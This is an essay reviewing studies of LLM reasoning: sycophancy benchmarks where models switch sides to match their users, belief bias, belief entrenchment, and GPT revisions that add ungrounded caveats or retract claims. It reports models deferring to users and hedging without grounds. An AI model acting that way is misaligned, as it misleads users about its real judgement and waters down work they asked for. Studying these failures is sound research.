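We can call the later replies a failure only if we know what the conclusion committed the model to. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) describes assertion as taking on obligations, so anyone who claims that Paris is the capital of France can't coherently deny that Paris is a city in France. By the same reasoning, a model that has called 145°F safe for a given holding time can't later call it unsafe for that time, but it can still recommend 165°F as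 an extra precaution. Returning to the official figure is a contradiction only if the model also takes back what it said about safety.

A model can also drift from an earlier position without contradicting itself. *Probing the Lack of Stable Internal Beliefs in LLMs* (2026) separates the two problems with a game of twenty questions, in which the model secretly chooses an object and answers yes-or-no questions about it. If the model says that the object is alive and later that it isn't, it has contradicted itself. But it may also switch to another object that fits all its previous answers, and the transcript will still look consistent. Similarly, if ChatGPT stopped using the 145°F result without denying it, a search for contradictory statements would miss the change.

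Hoffman's other example concerns Iran's missile strikes on US bases in Gulf states, after the US and Israel had attacked Iran. According to Hoffman, Claude concluded that the strikes were aimed at military targets and that debris and inaccuracy explained the civilian damage. Its next reply made an unsupported claim and added a paragraph of filler instead of building on this analysis. For about ten turns, xAI's chatbot Grok both affirmed and denied that the targets were exclusively military. ChatGPT immediately gave the answer that the other two gave only after Hoffman had pressed them.

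### What readers objected to

One of Hoffman's readers objected that companies train models to be cautious about wars and food safety, so it would be reasonable for them to defer to the official temperature. Hoffman replied that such training should make models hedge openly, but these models misunderstood questions, changed the subject and dropped results they had just stated.

Another reader of the Claude transcript couldn't see what Hoffman saw. The disputed paragraph was about whether a delay in the US attack had given Iran's government time to suppress protests. The reader agreed that Claude had become confused, but didn't think the confusion had much to do with whether Iran aimed at civilians. Hoffman had told Claude that the paragraph looked as if he had triggered a taboo. Claude agreed, vaguely at first, and became more specific only after he explained further. Claude may have been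 agreeing only because he was its user, so its agreement isn't independent confirmation.

Claude also wrote the summary of Hoffman's theory. A third reader would have preferred Hoffman to quote the suspicious passages and explain them himself. Hoffman agreed that a more careful write-up could have done this, but pointed out that much of the linked conversation consists of his own comments on Claude's replies. He says he cites the models as experimental subjects and not as authorities, even about themselves. For the poultry conversation, though, readers have only an abridged version that Claude prepared and Hoffman spot-checked.

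Hoffman had asked "fresh" private sessions of Claude to criticise the summary. A reader warned that such sessions could still see the user's custom instructions and might be able to look up past conversations. The reader had tested this some time earlier but later became less sure. Hoffman admitted he had assumed the opposite. If the warning is right, the sessions may have received some of the same guidance from Hoffman as the model they were criticising.

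Hoffman adds that he began the Iran conversations believing Iran was deliberately hitting civilian sites, so any influence from him should have pushed the models away from the answer they eventually gave. This is a fair point about his opening questions, but not about the later turns, when he was pressing the models towards that answer. The poultry example is more convincing because a return from 145°F to 165°F is easy to recognise.

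### Conceding to whoever is arguing

Pressing a model for ten turns can by itself produce agreement. Nogueira, Bonás and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Measuring Opinion Bias and Sycophancy via LLM-based Persuasion*, using llm-bias-bench, a set of 38 claims in Brazilian Portuguese about politics, science, philosophy and economics. They tested 13 models in five-turn conversations, with Claude Opus 4.6 playing the user.

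In the direct version, the simulated user asks for the model's opinion and becomes more insistent each time. In the indirect version, the user debates the claim with stronger arguments on each turn and never asks for the model's opinion. Each version is run with an undecided user, one who supports the claim and one who opposes it. A separate model then processes the conversation and classifies the last reply as agreeing with the claim, disagreeing with it, staying balanced or refusing to engage.

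Comparing a model's answers to the supporter and the opponent helps distinguish opinion from deference. A model that rejects homeopathy with both users has a stable position. If it rejects homeopathy with the opponent but endorses it with the supporter, it is mirroring its user, though either conversation alone would have suggested that it had an opinion.

The median model mirrored the user on 50% of the topics when asked directly and on 79% when the user argued. Nogueira and colleagues describe this as a two- to threefold increase, but the ratio of their medians is about 1.6. The change varied widely across models. Meta's Llama 4 Maverick went from 34% to 95%, while Claude Haiku 4.5 went from 5% to 8% and Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 fell from 32% to 24%.

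Even models that had taken a position of their own often abandoned it. Nogueira and colleagues took 200 cases in which a model had favoured one side while debating an undecided user, and had a new simulated user argue for the other side. The model changed sides in 71% of cases when Claude Opus 4.6 played the user, and in about 59% when two weaker models did. Haiku 4.5, Kimi K2 and Opus 4.6 changed sides in only 6–27% of cases, whichever model played the user.

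People who lead a model through an argument are usually arguing for its conclusion, so their conversations resemble the indirect version. The model may therefore accept some steps out of deference to the user. The same tendency should make it accept the conclusion too, and in this benchmark it usually did.

The benchmark can't show how often a model concedes the steps but rejects the conclusion. In the indirect version, Nogueira and colleagues tell the judge to look at whether the model conceded the user's arguments, because a model rarely states an opinion unless asked for one. Suppose a model replies that the user's figures are right and the foreign comparison is fair, but that the policy still seems unwise. The judge has to label the whole reply as agreement, disagreement or balance, so the data don't record that the model accepted two steps and rejected the conclusion.

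Nogueira and colleagues also had the judge assess every turn in a sample of conversations. Of the 289 conversations with usable results, 31.5% kept the same verdict throughout. Among conversations where the user was a supporter or an opponent, 44% began with a verdict that didn't match the user's side and ended with one that did. The published figures don't show how often a model followed the path Hoffman describes, accepting a conclusion and later returning to its old view.

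The results also show that a single conversation is weak evidence of how a model judges an argument. When Nogueira and colleagues reran 148 conversations with identical settings, the final verdict changed in 31, or about one in five.

Real users have a similar effect. For *Beyond One-Way Influence* (2025), Jiang, Caliskan and colleagues recruited 266 people to study opinions on 50 controversial topics. Some read a fixed statement and the others debated a chatbot. The people barely changed their opinions, but the chatbot moved towards theirs, and it moved further when it knew something about the person. Either side was most likely to shift when someone told a personal story, which suggests that the models weren't responding only to the strength of the arguments.

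### The missing experiment

No published study appears to have run a controlled test that leads a model through an argument using only steps the model itself has accepted. Such a test would also include the link from those steps to the conclusion, the model's credences, repeated runs and a control argument. A few studies include some of these elements.

The closest study is *Do LLMs have core beliefs?* (Sokol, Ganapini and Chawla, 2026), because its models made the concessions themselves. The researchers challenged eight models from October 2025 and eight successors from February 2026 on five well-established claims, including that 2 + 2 = 4 and that the Earth is round. The challenges used social pressure and general scepticism about what a model can know, but no evidence against the claims. Every model gave way at some point, either by endorsing the falsehood or by suspending judgement.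 Newer models held out longer and often rejected the challenger's premises. When they gave way, they typically first conceded a general point about the limits of their knowledge, then gave up a particular fact on that basis.

Giving way to an argument is nearly the opposite of discounting its conclusion. A model can admit that it has no way to check its own training and still be certain that 2 + 2 = 4, because that limitation gives it no particular reason to doubt the sum. It can also admit that it can't answer a clever argument and still keep its belief. Sokol and colleagues report that no model did this at the point where it gave way. In that setting, accepting the steps and rejecting the conclusion would have been the right response.

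Their dialogues continue for all 20 turns even after a model gives up its original claim, so they also record when it returns to that claim. A model that abandons the round Earth on one turn and returns to it on the next behaves much like ChatGPT with the poultry temperature, except that here the return is clearly an improvement. Whether returning is a fault depends on which position has better support. The published results can't show how often models give up a claim or return to it, because each cell combines five runs and shows only whether the model gave up its claim in at least one of them.

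Robinson, Williams and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Capabilities of LLMs for Persuasive Dialogue*, kept a running list of what each speaker had claimed, conceded and withdrawn in 192 political debates between people and models. Such a list could reveal a speaker who concedes every supporting claim but never the opponent's main one. But the researchers had assigned each speaker a left-wing or right-wing position to defend, which gave the speaker a reason to refuse the opponent's conclusion however credible it was.

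*Quantifying Cross-Query Contradictions in Multi-Query LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes an automatic check on a model's answers. A program translates each answer about a set of case documents into logical statements, and a solver tests whether all the statements so far can be true together. Suppose a model accepts that all the keys were in the safe and that the missing key was one of them. The solver will find a contradiction if the model then denies that the missing key was in the safe, but not if it answers "unknown", because that answer adds nothing that could conflict with the rest. A model that accepts every step and then calls the conclusion undetermined would therefore pass the check.

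### Whether it happens, and how often

Cisneros-Velarde's results establish that models sometimes reject a conclusion even when the record shows agreement to every supporting claim. They don't establish that the models had accepted those claims or that the claims were enough to support the conclusion. Hoffman's transcripts suggest that a model can work through the steps itself and then fail to use the result. None of these studies shows an unexplained discount when a model is led through an argument step by step, or counts how often a model attaches the same qualification to successive steps.

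There is also no usable estimate of how often this happens. In Cisneros-Velarde's dialogue version, the five models disagreed with between 1 and 21 of the 30 conclusions. If answers that took neither side also count as not accepting the conclusion, the range becomes 13 to 25, and Mistral 7B moves from the lowest figure to the highest. Hoffman's examples have no denominator, because he wrote about conversations that had caught his attention.

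The larger studies suggest that giving in is the more common problem, at least on contested subjects and under sustained argument. A model that accepts every step and then discounts the conclusion is therefore more surprising, but not necessarily wrong, since it may be one of the few that keep their own judgement. The rates will also go out of date quickly, since Sokol and colleagues' two groups of models differed after only four months. Among the models that Nogueira and colleagues tested, Haiku 4.5 would be a better place to look for the behaviour than Llama 4 Maverick, because it actively argued against the user's side on 21% of topics in the debates.

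## Why a model may not carry accepted steps to the conclusion

A model may reject a conclusion for a good reason, such as a doubt that the steps support it, or it may only be writing qualifications out of habit. If neither explains a low credence, at least four causes could. The model may lose track of the steps when combining them. It may find the conclusion implausible and let that affect its judgement of the argument. It may keep the view it started with. Or its developer may have trained it to be cautious about the subject. These causes can look identical in a transcript, but they should produce different results when a tester changes the subject, makes the conclusion more plausible or argues for the other side.

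### Losing track of the steps

A conclusion usually depends on several claims together, and a model that judges each claim correctly could still fail to combine them. Islam, Ameen and Hamid (2026), in *The Logic Chain Breaking Point*, tested 16 open-weight models on a very simple kind of argument. Each prompt listed rules such as "If X0 then X1" and "If X1 then X2", stated that X0 holds, and asked whether the last item in the chain was True, False or Indeterminate. The prompts used random meaningless labels in place of X0, X1 and so on, so knowledge of a subject couldn't help or hinder the models. The chains had from 1 to 128 steps.

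At 128 steps, 11 of the 16 models got every chain right, although one completed only three chains within its limits. Three others scored 95%, and two versions of DeepSeek-R1 scored lowest, at 85% and 70%. Most models were at or near 100% up to 64 steps, so if a model fails on a five-step walk, length alone is unlikely to be the reason.

The right answer to every one of these chains was True, so a model that always answered True would also have scored 100%.

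Another part of the benchmark helps check for this. The researchers gave the models a five-step chain and a statement that one of its middle items was false, and counted only Indeterminate as correct. The seven models trained to give short, direct answers had all scored 100% on the long chains, but here six scored zero and the seventh got 1 of 320 trials right. They usually still answered True, which may mean that they were following the chain or that they tend to answer True regardless. The results for OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b are more informative. It answered Indeterminate in 29 of 40 contradictory cases, so it doesn't always answer True, and it correctly answered all 18 of the 128-step chains it completed.

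Answering True to a contradictory set of premises isn't clearly a mistake, since the models were never told to answer Indeterminate when premises conflict, and in classical logic contradictory premises entail every statement. If it is a mistake, it is the opposite of discounting the conclusion, because the models drew the conclusion despite a reason not to.

Islam and colleagues also surrounded a four-step chain with irrelevant rules. Most models coped with 32 irrelevant rules, and the worst result was 65%, for a version of DeepSeek-R1 given 64. A user who digresses while walking a model through an argument may therefore cause some trouble, but probably not much.

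The benchmark leaves out most of what makes the ring-road argument difficult. Its rules are certain, the prompt contains every link, and the model gets the whole argument at once. In the ring-road case, the model has to weigh four facts together to judge what caused the fall in crashes. A model could be perfect at chains of certain rules and still combine several credences of 0.95 badly. Andrews and Sarkar found more incoherence when they asked about combinations of events. Islam and colleagues also didn't test any closed frontier models.

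If the model discounts the conclusion because it fails to combine the steps, the discount should be as large for an argument about fertiliser as for one about speed limits, and it should grow as the tester adds steps that the conclusion depends on.

### Judging the argument by its conclusion

Evans, Barston and Pollard (1983) studied belief bias in people by asking them to judge syllogisms, which are arguments with two premises and a conclusion. People often accepted an invalid syllogism if its conclusion was plausible. The bias also leads people to reject valid arguments for conclusions they find implausible, which is the effect that matters when a model goes through an argument step by step.

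"All mammals walk; whales are mammals; therefore whales walk" is a valid argument with a false conclusion. Someone who calls it invalid because whales swim is judging whether the conclusion is true rather than whether it follows from the premises.

Bertolazzi, Pezzelle and Bernardi (2025), in *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility*, found the same bias in ten Qwen and Gemma models. They built 1,280 syllogisms and asked the models whether each one was valid. Half had true conclusions, such as "Some dogs are canines", and half had false ones, such as "Some dogs are cats". The table gives the percentage of correct answers for two of the models, with and without written reasoning before the answer.

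| Syllogism | Qwen2.5-32B, no reasoning | Qwen2.5-32B, reasoning | Qwen3-14B, no reasoning | Qwen3-14B, reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Valid, plausible conclusion | 100.0 | 98.7 | 97.3 | 95.3 |
| Valid, implausible conclusion | 60.9 | 93.1 | 60.9 | 92.5 |
| Invalid, plausible conclusion | 67.5 | 86.6 | 90.8 | 99.1 |
| Invalid, implausible conclusion | 98.0 | 100.0 | 97.1 | 99.9 |

When they answered without reasoning, both models rejected about four in ten valid arguments when the conclusion was false, and almost none when it was true. This is the closest result in the research to a model rejecting a conclusion it should accept. Letting the models reason removed most of the effect.

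Bertolazzi and colleagues then looked for the cause inside the models. They averaged a model's internal activity over the syllogisms it labeled valid and subtracted the average for those it labeled invalid. This gave them a direction in the model's internal space that represents validity. They found a direction for plausibility in the same way, using single statements that the model labeled true or false. In these two models, the validity and plausibility directions had a cosine similarity of 0.48 to 0.64, where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated.

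Shifting a model's activity along the plausibility direction in its later layers could reverse its judgment of whether an argument was valid. Across 57 combinations of model and prompt, the bias tended to be stronger where the plausibility and validity directions were more alike. So a shared internal representation probably contributes to the bias, but it can't be the only cause, because written reasoning reduced the bias without making the directions any less alike. Bertolazzi and colleagues suspect that the overlap comes from training text, in which valid arguments usually have true premises, but they didn't test this.

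Newer and stronger models show much less of the bias. In *Understanding Syllogistic Reasoning in LLMs from Formal and Natural Language Perspectives*, Poddar, Sahoo and Ghosh (2026) gave 160 syllogisms to 14 models and compared each model's accuracy when logic and believability agree with its accuracy when they conflict. The gap was below 2 percentage points for the four best models: GPT-OSS-20B, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GLM-4.6. The largest gap was 46.9 points, for Llama 3.2 3B, a small model from Meta.

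The 46.9-point "belief bias" is less alarming than it looks. Half of the syllogisms use nonsense words ("All blargs are zimons"), and the researchers counted nonsense conclusions as unbelievable. Their published totals imply that 64 of the 82 syllogisms in the agreeing group are invalid, but only 20 of the 78 in the conflicting group. A model that called every syllogism invalid would get 78% right in the agreeing group and 26% in the conflicting group. Its "belief bias" would be 52 points, even though its answers did not depend on what any conclusion said.

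Llama 3.2 3B accepted only 16% of the valid syllogisms, so most of its gap probably reflects a general tendency to reject syllogisms. The two models with negative gaps, Gemma 3 27B and a version of Qwen3-Next, seem to have had the opposite tendency. They accepted about 90% of the valid syllogisms and many invalid ones too. Neither tendency affects the four best models, which got at least 97% right in both groups.

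The two studies seem to disagree about the effect of reasoning. Poddar and colleagues found that telling models to think step by step made no measurable difference. But their prompt still asked for a one-word response, which may have left some models little room to reason.

### Why a good syllogism score may not carry over

A model with almost no belief bias on syllogisms could still show it on a contested factual question. In the syllogism prompts, the model has to judge only whether the conclusion follows, so considering whether the conclusion is true is a mistake. In a walk, it has to judge how likely the conclusion is. It is entitled to use everything it knows, including evidence against the conclusion, but it may misjudge how much that evidence should count, even if it can ignore plausibility when told to.

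These tests also differ from a walk in their premises. A valid argument with a false conclusion must have a false premise, so the tests require the model to reason from claims like "All canines are cats" without believing them. In a walk, the model has accepted each step as true, and the conclusion is usually disputed rather than universally known to be false. The argument in a walk is also likely to make its conclusion probable rather than certain, and to have no fixed form that would settle whether the conclusion follows.

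If belief bias causes the discount, the discount should shrink when a tester keeps the form of the argument but replaces the implausible conclusion with a plausible one. The model should also accept weak arguments too readily when it already believes their conclusions, which a simple failure to combine steps wouldn't cause.

Belief bias affects the judgement of whether a conclusion follows, so it may lower the model's credence in the link. In the earlier ring-road example, the model had a real reason to rate the link at 0.50, so it could put the conclusion at 0.40 with no unexplained discount. If a model gives the link the same rating only because it finds the conclusion implausible, its numbers are still coherent, but the rating is biased. To detect this bias, the tester has to compare the rating with the one the model gives to an equally strong link in the fertiliser argument.

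### Holding on to a starting view

A model may agree that the steps of an argument support the conclusion and still end up close to the credence it had before going through them. Nobody can tell from a single conversation whether this is stubbornness, because the model's starting view may have been right. He, Shirado and colleagues (2025) addressed this problem in *Martingale Score* by looking for a pattern across many questions.

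Their measure relies on the principle that a rational person's current credence shouldn't predict whether new evidence will raise or lower it. Someone who expects to be more confident tomorrow already has a reason to be more confident today. Statisticians call a quantity whose expected future value equals its present value a martingale.

To test for this, He and colleagues took a model's credence at an earlier and a later point in its reasoning, for a large number of questions, and fitted a straight line:

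later credence − earlier credence = β1 × earlier credence + β0 + error

The Martingale Score is the slope, β1. A rational reasoner should score about zero. A positive score means that high credences tend to rise relative to low ones, which He and colleagues call belief entrenchment. If β1 is 0.10 and β0 is −0.05, a credence of 0.80 rises to 0.83 on average, and a credence of 0.20 falls to 0.17. Both move further from 0.5, in a direction that could have been predicted from their starting values.

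He and colleagues used GPT-4o to read each model's reasoning and assign the credences. They tested six models, including GPT-4o itself and DeepSeek R1, on three kinds of question: forecasts of real events, opinions from a Reddit forum where people invite others to change their minds, and decisions on whether a conference should accept a paper. They ran each model with no special instruction, with an instruction to think critically, and with one to favour its initial view.

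When a model reasoned by itself, 51 of the 54 combinations of model, instruction and subject had a positive score. The average was 0.037 for forecasts, 0.086 for papers and 0.103 for the Reddit opinions. For every model and instruction, the score was higher on the opinions than on the forecasts. That is a bad sign for walks about contested questions, where nobody can check the answer. These scores are per step of reasoning, so the effect may build up. Telling the model to think critically hardly helped: the average was 0.072, compared with 0.075 for no instruction.

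On the forecasts, where the outcome was known, combinations with larger scores also tended to have less accurate predictions, so the score seems to measure something harmful. It may also reflect some harmless changes in wording, since an answer that opens tentatively and ends with a verdict can sound more confident at the end even if the verdict was never in doubt.

Prasad and Nguyen (2025), in *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win*, found that models grew more confident while an opponent argued against them. In 60 debates among ten models, the average debater began by giving itself a 73% chance of winning and ended at 83%, even though only one side could win. Among models that debated copies of themselves and were told their chance was exactly 50%, the average still rose to 57%. But these were predictions of victory by debaters with assigned sides, and a debater can expect to win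 while arguing for a position it doesn't believe.

### The correction, and models that moved too far

Measuring credences with a judge introduces errors that distort the Martingale Score. Suppose a model's credence stays at 0.65 but the judge first reads it as 0.70. The next reading will probably be closer to 0.65, so the model's credence seems to have fallen when it hasn't changed. Errors like this push the slope down, and a perfectly rational model gets a negative score.

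Akke, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Sequential Decision Making Under Uncertainty in Biochemical Domains*, worked out a correction. They use the reading from one round earlier to help predict the change:

corrected score = Cov(change in credence, previous reading) / Cov(current reading, previous reading)

Cov is the covariance, which measures how much two quantities rise and fall together. The random error in the previous reading is unrelated to the errors in the current change, so it no longer creates a false slope. In a simulation of a rational reasoner with noisy readings, the original score was −0.035 and the corrected score was 0.002, which is indistinguishable from zero.

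They then gave five models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, a series of problems in chemistry and biology. In each round, a model chose a batch of experiments, such as combinations of solvent and temperature for a reaction, and received the results before choosing the next batch. Another model read the first model's reasoning and estimated the probability that the first model assigned to each option being part of the best combination.

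The corrected scores were negative throughout. The models changed their credences too much after each new set of results, rather than staying too close to their starting views. Their credences moved about three times as far in the first update as in a typical later one. The models also overreacted when Akke and colleagues disguised the chemistry using the names of cars, animals and trees, so the overreaction didn't depend on the models' prior knowledge.

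This doesn't overturn the earlier finding. Random measurement error lowers the score, and He and colleagues got positive scores despite it, so correcting for it would probably have raised theirs. The difference more likely comes from the task. The models in the earlier study mostly went over information they already had, while those in the chemistry study received new results every round. The chemistry study's models were also newer, which makes the two studies harder to compare.

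A walk brings in a new claim at each turn, as the experiments did, but its subject may be much more like the Reddit opinions. If overreaction carries over to walks, the model should move too far towards the conclusion with each step it accepts, and there would be no discount to explain. That would fit the persuasion studies, in which many models gave in to their users. If entrenchment carries over, accepted steps will make little lasting difference. No study has measured the score during a walk.

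Testing whether a model systematically discounts conclusions would require arguments on both sides. The martingale principle applies to evidence that could have pointed either way. If a user only ever argues for the conclusion, even a rational model's belief will move in a predictable direction.

Attachment to a starting view and belief bias both produce a larger discount when the model already thought the conclusion unlikely. They should differ in how the model rates the link between the steps and the conclusion. A model with belief bias tends to deny that the conclusion follows, whereas a model attached to its starting view can rate the link at 0.85, give the steps high credences and still return to its original credence in the conclusion, leaving a discount that those ratings don't explain.

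### What 241 models said about AI risk

Some answers make a model look attached to a view when there is no evidence that it is. Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, asked 241 models for the probability that advances in AI will cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power. The median answer was 10%, and the middle 90% of answers ranged from 3.5% to 15.8%. When 1,321 AI researchers answered the same question, the median was 5%, and the middle 90% of answers ranged from 0% to 70%.

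Kauk asked each model the question at every available reasoning setting. More reasoning barely changed the estimates but widened the models' stated uncertainty, mostly upwards. Compared with medium reasoning, the top of the 90% interval was 1.5 percentage points lower with no reasoning and 2.7 points higher with maximum reasoning.

Individual estimates could move up and down a good deal while the average stayed at 10%, so the stable average doesn't show that thinking longer can't change a model's opinion. By the martingale principle, a rational reasoner's average credence also shouldn't change predictably just because it thinks for longer. The models received no arguments, so the result can't show that they resist arguments.

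Kauk thinks the answers probably reflect the models' training data, including published surveys of experts, and 18% of the explanations referred to surveys, experts, forecasters or the like. A number that a model picked up from surveys may be poorly reasoned, but the model might still change it in response to a good argument. The estimate for a typical model rose from 7.0% at the cheapest end of the price range to 13.2% at the most expensive end, where models tend to be more capable.

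The survey still gives a baseline for measuring how far an argument about AI risk moves a model, since someone making the argument can expect the model to start near 10%. One answer isn't enough to find a particular model's starting point, though, because the reliability of a single run was only 0.54 on a scale where 1 is perfect, compared with 0.85 for the average of five.

### Trained caution

After a model has learned to predict text, its developer trains it further to behave well in conversation. If this training rewards balanced and noncommittal answers about contested subjects, the model may learn to give them even when one side has the better argument. It could learn to discount conclusions that sound controversial by stating lower probabilities for them. It could also learn to keep its opinion to itself or to decline to help with something, but neither of these is a discount.

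This cause has the least evidence of the four. Kauk suggests that developers' choices help explain why the models' estimates are so close together, but the survey can't separate the effect of those choices from that of shared training text. One of Hoffman's readers suggested something similar about wars and food safety, also without testing it.

As a control, Bertolazzi and colleagues also found a direction for whether a request is harmless. It was only weakly related to the direction for validity, with a cosine similarity of at most 0.17 in absolute value. So in those models, judgements of harm and validity don't seem to overlap as judgements of truth and validity do. But the syllogisms were about things like dogs and cats, which a model has no reason to be careful about.

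A model can believe a conclusion and still be right not to act on it, though people often confuse refusing to act with refusing to believe. Suppose a model gives a probability of 0.80 to the claim that the lower limit prevented crashes, but declines when a user asks it to recommend the same limit for every road in the county. If a good recommendation would gain 1 unit and a bad one would lose 9, the recommendation is worth making only above a probability of 0.90. At 0.80, the expected result is 0.80 × 1 − 0.20 × 9 = −1, a loss of 1 unit.

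A model may accept an argument for doing something dangerous and still refuse to do it. It may reasonably suspect that a clever user has found a flaw in its reasoning that it can't see, and being wrong may do very serious harm. But it shouldn't refuse by reporting a low probability for the conclusion, because someone who asked only for the probability would then get a false answer.

Developers publish guidance on how their models should behave, such as Anthropic's constitution for Claude and OpenAI's Model Spec. A tester who suspects trained caution should check the exact instructions in the version that applied to the model. An instruction to present several views, or to keep out of political arguments, could explain why a model won't state a conclusion. It wouldn't explain why a model gives the conclusion a probability of 0.40 when its own answers require 0.75. Even an instruction that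 matches the behaviour only shows what the developer wanted. Training doesn't always produce the intended behaviour, and the same behaviour could also come from the text the model learned from.

Trained caution should depend on how sensitive the subject is, not on which side the user takes. An entrenched model that starts at 0.20 should discount arguments for the conclusion and readily accept arguments against it, while a cautious model should discount both and stay near the middle. The two causes would also give Martingale Scores of opposite sign. Entrenchment raises high credences and lowers low ones, which makes the slope positive, and a pull towards 0.50 does the reverse. Overreaction and noisy readings can also make the slope negative, so a negative score is a reason to suspect caution only after the correction, and only if the model reacts normally to an argument of the same form about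 fertiliser.

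## Recognising and counting qualifications

Credences show how far a model discounts a conclusion, but not whether it keeps giving the same reason. To find that out, a tester has to read the replies and count how often each reason appears, and the count depends on what the tester treats as a repeat. Comparing wording isn't enough, because "This may not generalise" and "one town can't tell us much about others" express the same worry, while "The figures may be too low" and "the figures may be too old" express different ones.

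### Coding a qualification

A tester can record four things about each qualification:

- The reason, which is whatever the model says could be wrong. Some qualifications give none ("it's complicated").
- The target, which is the part of the argument that the reason would damage if it were true. This may be the fact, the importance of the fact, the linking claim or the conclusion.
- The support, which is anything in the material the model received that backs up the reason.
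- The effect on the stated position. The model may still assert the claim in full, assert it less firmly, limit it to certain conditions or reject it.

Reasons are the hardest to compare. A workable rule is to count two reasons as the same if the same evidence would settle both. Crash figures from other towns would settle both "this may not generalise" and "one town can't tell us much about others", so those two count as the same reason. "Two years is a short time" is a different reason because settling it would take a longer run of figures from the same road, though a hurried coder might label all three "limited data".

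Two qualifications are the same if they have the same reason and the same target. If only the reasons match, the model may be counting one doubt twice. Support and effect show how much a repeat matters, but they don't determine whether two qualifications are the same.

Here are five invented replies about the ring road, taken from different runs:

| Question and reply | Reason | Target | Support in the material | Effect |
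|---|---|---|---|---|
| A. Crash figures: "Yes, but this may not generalise." | Other places may differ | Importance of the fact | None | Accepts in full |
| B. Traffic: "Correct, though one town can't tell us much about others." | Other places may differ | Importance of the fact | None | Accepts in full |
| C. Crash figures: "Yes, although the police may have missed some minor crashes." | Undercounting | The fact | None | Accepts less firmly |
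| D. Conclusion: "It may have, but towns tend to lower limits after a bad spell, so crashes might have fallen anyway." | Ordinary years follow bad ones | Linking claim | None | Accepts less firmly |
| E. Conclusion: "These figures don't establish that, because they may not generalise." | Other places may differ | Linking claim | None | Rejects |

A and B are the same qualification in different words. E raises the same doubt again at the linking claim, where it leads the model to reject the conclusion.

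Coders could easily disagree about the support for B, since the figures do come from one town. The coding instructions should require support to be relevant to the claim the user made, which here concerns only the ring road.

D also has no support in the material, but it is the best objection of the five. So an ungrounded qualification can still be *warranted*, meaning that a careful reader who knows the subject would want it. A tester needs to judge whether a qualification is warranted separately from whether it is grounded, usually with more information than the model had.

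### Adding doubts and withdrawing claims

*Defensive Writing in GPT Models* (Liao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) coded support and effect separately on a large scale. The models it studied were revising scientific papers, not answering questions in a walk, but in both tasks a model receives claims and may return them with added doubts.

They took 77 paragraphs from 20 computer science papers that appeared before ChatGPT's release in November 2022, so no chatbot had helped write them. Each of twelve models revised every paragraph to withstand peer review. Eight were versions of OpenAI's GPT, and the other four came from Anthropic, DeepSeek and xAI. Each model was given only the paragraph and a phrase giving its location in the paper.

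Another model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, then compared each sentence of the revision with the original paragraph and gave it one of seven labels. The examples in this table are invented and are about the ring road.

| Label | Example | Ungrounded? |
|---|---|---|
| Not-shown statement | "These figures alone don't establish that the limit worked." | Yes |
| Ungrounded doubt | "The winters may have been milder after the change." | Yes |
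| Grounded limitation | "The figures cover only two years on each side." | No |
| Generic scope | "In the setting examined, crashes fell." | Yes |
| Future work | "The town could try the limit on other roads." | No |
| Claim | "Crashes fell by almost half." | No |
| Other | "The ring road circles the town." | No |

A sentence that fits several labels gets the one nearest the top. The main measure is the number of ungrounded sentences per 100 words. A not-shown statement counts as ungrounded even when it faithfully repeats the authors' own caution. Liao and colleagues coded the original paragraphs in the same way, so the effect mostly cancels out when they compare the two.

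To assess the effect on the authors' position, the coder listed each claim in the original and recorded whether the revision kept, strengthened, weakened or dropped it, limited it to the tested settings, or retracted it. A retraction is a statement that the claim is false, that nobody has shown it, or that it holds only in a narrower form. Liao and colleagues call a claim softened if the revision weakened it or limited it to the tested settings.

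The table gives results for some of the models. The first column covers paragraphs that analyse results, and the other two cover all four kinds of paragraph in the study.

| Writer | Ungrounded qualifications per 100 words | Claims softened | Claims retracted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original authors | 0.04 | – | – |
| GPT-4o | 0.04 | 15% | 0.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.10 | 24% | 0.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.47 | 28% | 0.6% |
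| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.48 | 27% | 0.6% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 1.30 | 38% | 7.9% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.08 | 12% | 0.4% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 0.04 | 8% | 0.2% |
| Grok 4.7 | 0.18 | 17% | 1.0% |

GPT-5.5 added more than ten times as many ungrounded qualifications as the authors wrote, but retracted almost no claims. GPT-6 Astra wrote an ungrounded qualification about every 77 words, and it also retracted at least one claim in about 40% of the result-analysis paragraphs.

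Two PhD students then checked a sample of the changes against the full papers. The sample came from revisions made with a version of the prompt that asked the model to address a reviewer's likely concerns. Both students identified 18 of GPT-6 Astra's changes as retractions. They agreed that 13 of these were warranted and 1 was unnecessary, and disagreed about the other 4. They also judged 60 ungrounded qualifications, most of them by GPT-6 Astra. They agreed that 36 were redundant, meaning of no use to a careful reader though not wrong, that 16 were warranted, and that 3 were wrong.

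The more drastic change was usually the better one. In one case, GPT-6 Astra withdrew a paper's explanation of a result that seemed to depend on input length. This was warranted because the paper had never separated length from other differences between its datasets. In another case, the change was unnecessary. A paper had stated that one journal's plain-language summaries simplify more, and the model replied that "authorship and length alone do not establish the degree of simplification". The paper's readability scores did establish it, but the model hadn't seen them.

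If a tester adds retractions and extra qualifications together, the total is hard to interpret. In a walk, a model that accepts four steps plainly and rejects the conclusion for a stated reason may be doing what GPT-6 Astra did in its warranted retractions. But if a model accepts every step and the conclusion, and attaches a caveat each time, it is mostly making its answers longer.

### How the request changes the count

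The number of qualifications also depended heavily on the instruction. When Liao and colleagues asked the twelve models only to polish a paragraph, the models produced 0.02 to 0.06 ungrounded qualifications per 100 words across all kinds of paragraph, close to the authors' 0.04. GPT-6 Astra's rate was 0.03 with this instruction and 0.94 when told that the paragraph had to hold up under review.

The effect also occurred when the request didn't mention peer review. In a later comparison, GPT-6 Astra's rate was 0.77 when asked to revise for peer review, 0.61 when asked for a scientifically accurate paragraph, and 0.39 when asked to state each claim as strongly as the evidence warrants. Even 0.39 is far above the polishing rate. Asking the model to address a reviewer's likely concerns had the largest effect, while asking it to maximise the chance of acceptance had a much smaller one.

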